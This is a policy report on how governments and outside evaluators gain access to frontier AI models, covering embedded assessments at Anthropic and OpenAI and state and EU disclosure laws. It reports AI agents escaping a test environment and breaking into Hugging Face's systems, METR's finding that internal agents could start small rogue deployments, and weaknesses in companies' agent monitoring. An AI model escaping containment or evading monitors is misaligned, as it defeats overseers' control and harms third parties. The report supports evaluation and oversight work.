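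Britain's main argument is that the risks cross borders. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the country to act as an "honest broker" and help draw up one set of global standards for frontier AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argues that AI companies cannot regulate themselves. Britain also has a direct interest in the test results. The heads of its intelligence services have warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI against sensitive infrastructure (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). An attacker can use an American model against a British hospital, so British officials need to know what the model can do.

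A rule that American bodies test first need not exclude Britain, but it could leave British testers very little time. If US testers had taken the first 30 of the 42 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its release to partners, British testers would have had 12 days left, eight of them weekdays. The two countries' institutes could avoid this by testing in parallel.

Exclusion does more harm. Without access to Mythos 5.1, British testers could still have used the public Fable 5.1, but its filters make it a poor guide to the stronger version's cyber skills. Because CAISI had stopped publishing, blocking UK AISI also deprived Americans of independent government test results on their own country's models.

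On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Narayan. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report on the story carried by The Straits Times, says developers could again give Britain early access without displeasing the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher describes the change as restoring access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Reuters report is more cautious, because companies that are allowed to share a model don't have to. UK AISI still needs the developer's consent, and the dispute showed that it may also need the US government's.

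### Who learns the results

The effect of a secret government test is easiest to see in the identity from the start of the report. In the invented example there, the strongest internal model had a capability of 160 and the latest published result was 132. Suppose a government institute now tests that model well enough to measure 152.

| | No government test | Secret government test | Published government test |
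|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest internal model (C) | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Strongest model tested (A) | 150 | 160 | 160 |
| Best outside measurement (M) | 138 | 152 | 152 |
| Latest published result (P) | 132 | 132 | 152 |
| Gap for officials with the result | 28 | 8 | 8 |
| Gap for the public | 28 | 28 | 8 |

A secret test reduces the gap from 28 points to eight for the officials who see the result, but the gap stays at 28 for everyone else. The test removes C − A and reduces A − M from 12 points to eight, but M − P grows from six to 20. Better access doesn't improve the public's estimate in this case, because that estimate depends only on what somebody publishes.

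Not all officials learn the result. According to Transformer, in spring 2026 the NSA was using Mythos Preview while CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure, had no access to it. Central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that they were at a disadvantage because Anthropic had limited the model largely to American organisations. A legislator voting on an AI bill may know only what the press has reported.

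The public can sometimes infer what a government found in testing from how it acts. When OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, outsiders could guess that officials took the model's capabilities seriously, but could not tell which test had caused the concern, how high the model had scored, or whether the request was only a precaution.

There are good reasons to keep some details of government testing secret. If testers published their questions, companies could train models on them and make the scores meaningless. A detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Publishing classified test material could reveal what a government knows about weapons or about its rivals' software. Developers might also refuse to hand over unrestricted models if they expected testers to publish every weakness. A hostile state could use high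 published scores to identify which models are worth stealing. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, believes that AI companies' security would not prevent such a theft.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

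Secrecy is much easier to justify for test questions and attack methods than for overall results. UK AISI published how often Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack, but did not give readers the means to repeat it. If even a number would help an attacker, an institute could publish a range or wait until defenders had fixed the flaws. For each evaluation it now keeps private, CAISI could at least name the model and the field tested, and say how many days it had for testing and whether the model did better than the best public one.

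## Evaluators working inside the developer

When a company keeps its strongest model for its own research instead of releasing it, outsiders can measure the model only if the company lets them in. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work with a developer's internal systems, documents and staff, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat producers, but the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer took place only in March 2026.

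### What evaluators can learn on the inside

An evaluator who tests through an interface sends tasks to one version of a model and records the answers. If a score looks wrong, the evaluator can run more tasks or write to the developer. An evaluator working inside the company could also ask the engineer who trained the model, look up the company's own result on that test and try an earlier checkpoint. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, most of whose authors work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, predicts that such assessments will be deeper and more flexible. Embedded evaluators can also compare what staff tell them with what they see, which helps them notice omissions.

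Access to unreleased models reduces C − A, the part of the gap that comes from testing an older or weaker model than the developer's best. Embedded evaluators do not have to wait for a planned release, so they could examine an exploratory model like Anthropic's Model 2. With access to training checkpoints, they could see a new ability appear before the model is finished.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, as METR does, that testing just before release comes too late for some dangers. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most outside tests happen much later in development than this incident did.

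Internal results and staff knowledge help evaluators estimate A − M, the part of the gap that comes from the test. The developer may have run the same tasks with a better harness or a larger budget, and evaluators who can read those results will see how far the outside score falls short. Embedded evaluators could also interview the employees whose experience was Anthropic's main basis for judging Claude Mythos Preview. The evaluators would need to see the work itself too, because staff at first overestimated the model's contribution.

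Some problems remain even when evaluators work inside the developer. METR would still have too few tasks longer than 16 hours, and if the developer's own staff have failed to elicit a capability, the evaluators may fail too.

Working on site can also be safer for the developer. Remote evaluators need login details that work over the internet, and a thief who stole them might be able to take the model's weights. On site, evaluators can use the company's own devices in a secure room. Developers who refuse to allow fine-tuning or access to a model's internal activity over the internet might allow them on site.

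### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* aimed to look at companies instead of releases, as embedded assessments do, though it was not one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw reasoning. They also provided non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving.

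The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview eight days into the assessment, and the first partners received the model three weeks after the assessment ended. An assessment on a fixed schedule can therefore cover models the public has not heard of.

METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents were probably capable enough to start such a deployment, but not to keep it running against serious efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

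The conclusion covers internal agents in general. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, so the report does little to show which company was ahead.

METR gave each company a private report, and each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. None had the right to approve the public report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier contracts. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

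The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. A company could also withdraw silently until it had approved any of its non-public information for the report. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left, and a company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave.

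METR published the report on May 19, 64 days after the assessment window closed. The best models would have gained about 2.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time, at a rate of 15 points a year.

### The first embedded assessments

In the March pilot, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise.

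After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The researchers had found gaps in the transcripts, and they received a more complete set only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have drawn conclusions from incomplete records.

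The team had six days, but it was small and could not run the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. It also had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the team's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

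The two nonprofits each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a separate pilot from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes strict terms, under which OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary on October 22, 10 weeks after the work ended, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

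Both pilots found previously unknown weaknesses in the companies' systems for monitoring their own agents. None of these three exercises was designed to measure how capable a model was, though the Hugging Face incident had already shown that OpenAI's agents could break into another company's systems.

### The promises of September

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI that day and spoke of "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

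Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

The proposed terms were stricter at first. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some of them. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The sources are anonymous, but their account is consistent with older OpenAI contracts, which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing.

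### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

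Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is currently in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

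Anthropic has also engaged Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

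An early result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5 and examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

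Even so, METR's access added to the public record. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in its private report, where its central estimate was a speedup just below twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

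Anthropic's public statement fit its private estimate, but it would have fit a factor of 1.3 equally well. The difference matters because one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that compresses two years of research progress into one. Readers could learn how close the company thought it was to that pace from METR's assessment, but not from the August statement.

### OpenAI's November agreements

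On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has preliminarily agreed to test its monitoring again. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Transluce, another independent evaluator, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

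OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the agreements' terms and points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, adds the limits on Apollo's access. Where the September statements gave no detail, the first column below relies on the ordinary meaning of "employee-like".

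| | September promise | November terms |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access to internal systems | A separate topic for each organisation; Apollo's access covers only agreed claims |
| Models | Those an employee could use | For Apollo, selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints; for METR, checkpoints from one training run |
| Staff contact | As between colleagues | Apollo may speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved and may suggest others |
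| Publication | "Editorial independence" for assessors | Two reports from Apollo with its own conclusions; Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings |
| Redaction | OpenAI may protect sensitive information | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions |
| Duration | Ongoing, if Altman meant to match Amodei in full | Four months for Apollo; a first phase for METR |

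Apollo's work is still much larger than earlier tests. Six people working for four months will put in about 520 working days in total, roughly 35 times the 15 days of METR's pilot at Anthropic.

Little of that time is meant for measuring capability, since all four agreements are mainly about how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. But METR can run its own experiments on checkpoints from OpenAI's largest training run, so it will probably learn a good deal about their capabilities. Whether the public also learns about them will depend partly on what OpenAI treats as confidential.

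### The dispute over employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. Her criticism appears in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

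If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee who has seen an internal model do something surprising would therefore find it hard to tell Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

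Employees may have another reason for caution. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI's explanation is correct, the fear Balesni described could make staff less open with evaluators.

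Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that it is giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review. It also said that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they learned informally.

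The critics are right about the plain meaning of the words, since few employees need their company's permission to talk to a colleague. Mowshowitz agrees that the terms fall short of the promise, but he welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and OpenAI signed voluntarily. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but in November it accepted less and described the pilot as an ambitious first step.

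Part of the disagreement is about how an assessment should work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. The claims give evaluators a clear question to answer and help determine what access they need. But evaluators may miss a problem that no claim covers, and finding such problems is one of the main reasons to bring them inside.

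Embedded evaluators could use the same method to test claims about capability. Suppose OpenAI claimed that none of its internal models could complete UK AISI's 32-step network attack. The evaluators could have the strongest checkpoint attempt it with the company's best harness and a large budget. One success would disprove the claim, while repeated failures would put an upper bound on the model's success rate under those conditions.

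### GovAI's design questions

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before they begin.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three at least, with more areas later |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees who do similar work; the developer explains any refusal |
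| How long does the assessment last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous, with flexible periodic reviews until that is feasible |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes, besides the continuous work |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
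| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, under the evaluator's editorial control |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body; later also a government for the worst cases |

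The developer would also publish a reply saying which recommendations it intends to adopt, and report on its progress.

A simple calculation shows how current quarterly reports would keep the public. Suppose evaluators publish every T months and need d months to turn their findings into a report. The latest findings are d months old on the day of publication and d + T months old just before the next report. Their average age is

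d + T/2

If preparation takes two months, as it did for the *Frontier Risk Report*, quarterly reports would be three and a half months old on average, or about 4.4 index points behind. Yearly reports would be eight months old on average, or 10 points behind. Cutting preparation to one month would help as much as moving from quarterly to monthly reports.

The paper's list of areas to examine omits capability because the paper focuses on how companies manage the risks of using AI internally. A developer could follow every recommendation without telling the public how capable its best model is. One remedy would be for developers to publish, alongside these reports, benchmark scores for their internal models at least every 90 days, as Charnock and colleagues propose. Embedded evaluators could check those scores and say whether the developer had left out a stronger model.

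### The evaluators' minimum conditions

On September 18, six days after the promises, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It had more than 200 signatories by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. Its five conditions are:

- Evaluators are independent, with full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer.
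- Each developer hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, can speak freely to the company's board, and face only a narrow redaction process with a time limit.
- Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and funding continues after such findings.
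- Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff, except where sensitive data belongs to customers or other third parties.

Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to the condition on access than OpenAI's terms for Apollo. Excluding model architecture might still breach that condition, depending on whether Anthropic's own senior risk assessors can see it. OpenAI does better on variety, since four organisations will examine its work from different angles, while only METR has the highest level of access at Anthropic. Accenture would have to show that it does no other significant business with Anthropic, which may be harder for a large consulting firm than for a small nonprofit.

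Some signatories stand to benefit from these conditions. The chief executive of Transluce signed the letter two months before OpenAI chose his organisation as an assessor, and better access would make its work easier. That does not make the conditions unreasonable, but developers who call them one-sided are right that evaluators did much of the drafting.

### Trade secrets

Companies worry that evaluators will take valuable knowledge to a rival. Someone who works in the building for months will overhear conversations and learn how engineers solve problems, and a device policy can't make them forget it. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. GovAI's paper also suggests a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, but notes that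 the developer's own employees may be free to join one without waiting.

Most of these measures weaken the assessment. An employee is less likely to speak frankly if another employee is in the room, and METR had asked developers in October to allow private interviews. A rule against working at two companies would force METR to divide its small staff between Anthropic and OpenAI. A waiting period seems least harmful to the findings because it applies only after the work is finished.

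Redaction is harder, because evidence of how capable a model is, or how fast it is improving, may be exactly what a rival wants to know. A company can act in good faith and still remove most of the evidence for a conclusion, as METR's November assessment shows. Publishing a range, or a comparison with the best public model, might often protect the secret and still inform the reader.

### Legal exposure and staff time

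A company that admits evaluators takes on a legal risk it would otherwise avoid, because their notes could end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. OpenAI has reason to consider this risk, because California sued it in the same week that it announced its four assessors. The lawsuit cites 80 incidents that the state's attorney general considers a loss of control.

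According to GovAI's paper, developers will largely have to bear this risk, since finding problems is the purpose of the work. Evaluators can promise to warn the company of any legal demand for their records, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. The paper also mentions contracts that let a developer withdraw before publication. Such contracts would protect the developer but bring back the main weakness of METR's four-company pilot, which was that a company with bad results could leave unnoticed.

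A developer's staff can manage the work of hosting evaluators fairly easily. They have to vet the evaluators, provide equipment and answer questions, but they already do much the same for every new employee. Evaluation organisations have far fewer people to spare. If METR sends its most experienced staff to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, it may have to run fewer pre-release tests, and companies without embedded evaluators could receive less scrutiny than before.

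### Evaluators who grow close to their hosts

METR openly acknowledges the pressure it faces because its access depends on the companies it works with. In the four-company report, it says that its need for good relationships influenced the option to leave silently and its reluctance to contest redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR and Redwood acknowledged that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies when they drafted and edited the Hugging Face report. They stand by their conclusions in both cases. Readers can guess that the pressure favours the company, but they cannot estimate how much it changed the reports.

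Payment can make an evaluator more dependent on the developer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Goodfire's role is also closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

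Having several evaluators helps if they examine the same question, because a lenient report would then stand out beside a stricter one. OpenAI's assessors mostly cover separate topics, so few of their reports can be compared this way. Evaluators may also be lenient because they hope to work for the developer later. American banking law addresses this risk by making certain senior examiners wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. AI developers and evaluators could write the same rule into their contracts, though some of the few people qualified for the work might then decline it.

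## Laws that require disclosure or outside testing

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and OpenAI chose which of its employees Apollo Research may approach. A law can require such access, or at least require companies to report what they know. The European Union and three American states have passed laws aimed at the most capable models. The EU has its AI Act and a Code of Practice that details how companies can comply. Among the states, California passed the first law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), followed by New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). In September 2026, California added SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern AI auditors. The table also includes a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA).

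| Law | Does it cover models used only internally? | Does it require outside testers? | Who receives the information? | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Partly; the line between exempt research and internal use is unclear | Yes, for companies that sign the Code, with two exceptions | The European Commission's AI Office | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
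| California SB 53 | Yes, mainly through confidential summaries | No | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not specifically | No; they set rules for auditors | State agencies; the legislature also gets auditors' reports on their methods | SB 813 from January 1, 2027, with criteria for auditors due a year later |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, mainly through confidential summaries | No | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
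| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, mainly through confidential summaries | A yearly audit of compliance, but no capability test | The public, the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Federal AIREA (bill) | Yes on paper, but its ban applies only to release | Testing through a federal programme | The Department of Energy | Introduced September 29, 2025 |

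### The European Union

Under the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The Act does not require outside testing, but Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice's safety chapter, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This is the closest any law in force comes to a general duty to let outsiders measure capability, although it binds only companies that chose to sign.

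A signatory may go without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. It may also do so if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions leave room for error. The developer makes the comparison with the reference model, so a test that understates the new model's capabilities could also exempt it from the outside evaluation that would have exposed the mistake. And because there are so few qualified evaluators, a company could search in good faith and find none available.

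The Code also requires "appropriate" access for evaluators, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. In their paper on evaluators' access, Charnock and colleagues object that the Code does not explain what these standards mean in practice, and suggest matching them to the paper's access levels, AL1 to AL3. Until someone defines the standards, a company can defend black-box access as best practice if its rivals offer nothing deeper. But if two or three leading companies let evaluators fine-tune their models, the others would find it harder to call a refusal appropriate.

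Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had powers that neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. It can demand documents from a company. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. The company must give access through an API or other technical means, which can include source code. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

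### The American state template

Illinois is the third state to adopt the same core template, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The details below come mostly from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the newest and most demanding of the three laws.

The Illinois law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the EU's "high impact capabilities" criterion, a computing threshold can be applied without first measuring a model's capability. But it would miss a very capable model trained with less computing power.

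A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report has to summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and the extent of any outside evaluators' involvement. It does not have to include benchmark scores, and a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

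The developer must also send the state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. Illinois exempts these summaries from its freedom of information law, and only officials who need them may see them. Regulators could learn more from the summaries, but the public will learn little. From 2029, the agency will publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on safety incidents.

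Developers must report a serious incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. In all three states, the deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The legal definition of an incident is narrow, though. If a company's agents again broke into another company's systems, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody was hurt, Illinois would probably require a report only if the damage was enormous or the agents had deceived their own developer to get around its controls. The deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

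Employees can also tell regulators what a summary leaves out. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, and both states require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The Illinois law covers reports to state and federal authorities and to managers or colleagues with the right responsibilities, but not to outside evaluators. These provisions would therefore not protect an OpenAI employee for speaking to Apollo Research, though other whistleblower law might.

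### An audit can pass without a capability test

Illinois goes further than the other states by requiring audits. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the section of the law that covers the framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the rest of the law takes effect a year earlier, except for the duty to publish a framework, which also begins in 2028.

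The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on site. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions, and describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. It may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm like Accenture could audit a company with which it does other business.

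A developer can pass such an audit even if nobody has measured the model properly. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a cyberattack test on every new model and to add protections if the score exceeds 50 percent. The model scores 30 percent with a basic harness, but would have scored 70 percent with a better one. An auditor would find that the developer ran the promised test, recorded the score and correctly applied its own threshold, but the score on the public record would be 40 points too low.

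An auditor could catch the error if the developer also promised in its framework to meet a certain standard of elicitation. But Illinois can penalise the developer for not following the framework it wrote, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less. The developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which makes it awkward to weaken a framework later but does not address one that was vague from the start.

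An Illinois auditor could get closer to assessing capability by checking the developer's statements about catastrophic risk. The same section of the law forbids such statements if they are materially false or misleading, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. To check compliance, the auditor may need to examine the evidence behind a claim that a model cannot help build a weapon, for example by reading the transcripts or comparing the published score with other internal results. However, the law does not require the auditor to run the model.

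California's SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating auditors, called "independent verification organizations". The criteria include technical expertise and independence from the companies being assessed. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is an assessment of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law, and no developer has to undergo one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

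A developer might still want an audit, because if it is sued over harm caused by its AI, an audit that followed the standards would count as relevant evidence, though not conclusive proof. The designated organisations must report every year on their methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require them to publish their findings about any model. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists AB 1405 as becoming law on the same day, September 9. That law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to a news report by Ramos.

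The California and Illinois laws could complement each other. Illinois requires audits but has no state process for approving auditors. California is building such a process, though it doesn't require audits, so a developer that has to hire an auditor in 2028 could choose one that California has designated. This still wouldn't give either state the outside testing of models that the EU's Code calls for.

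The penalties also differ greatly. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for today's largest developers the share would be far smaller. A company that considered an audit very damaging might prefer to pay the fine, although it would have to explain to its customers why it had refused the audit.

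### Federal law and the states

AIREA would go beyond summaries by requiring developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Developers could not release a model without complying. When Newsom signed SB 813 a year after AIREA was introduced, McNerney's office still described the federal government as "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. Federal testers have instead depended on the voluntary agreements described earlier for access.

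Congress could also override (pre-empt) the state laws with a weaker federal law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

Illinois's law lets developers comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if that standard is at least substantially equivalent and requires independent audits. This would spare companies duplicate work, but it would not preserve the Illinois audit requirement if Congress pre-empted the state law without requiring audits of its own.

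### Why a duty triggered by release misses internal models

The clearest account of this problem is *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper published in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. Product law usually imposes duties when a product is sold or released, which can be too late for an AI model, as METR argued about pre-release testing.

The state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Anthropic would therefore never have to publish a transparency report for Model 2, which it does not intend to release. For a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the report would be due when the first partners received the model, six weeks after staff began using it. Illinois also does not count access for evaluation as deployment. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer would have to announce a model before letting anyone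 test it, but it means an outside test can take place without a public report.

Quarterly summaries fill part of this gap. Suppose a company uses a model internally for L days before releasing it and sends a summary every 91 days. If the model's start date has nothing to do with the reporting schedule and L is less than 91, the chance that no summary falls due before the release is

1 − L/91

If a company uses a model internally for six weeks before releasing it, there is a 54 percent chance that officials who relied on the summaries would first read about the model after its release. They would also receive a summary only if the company had assessed the model's catastrophic risk, and the summary need not include the data behind that assessment.

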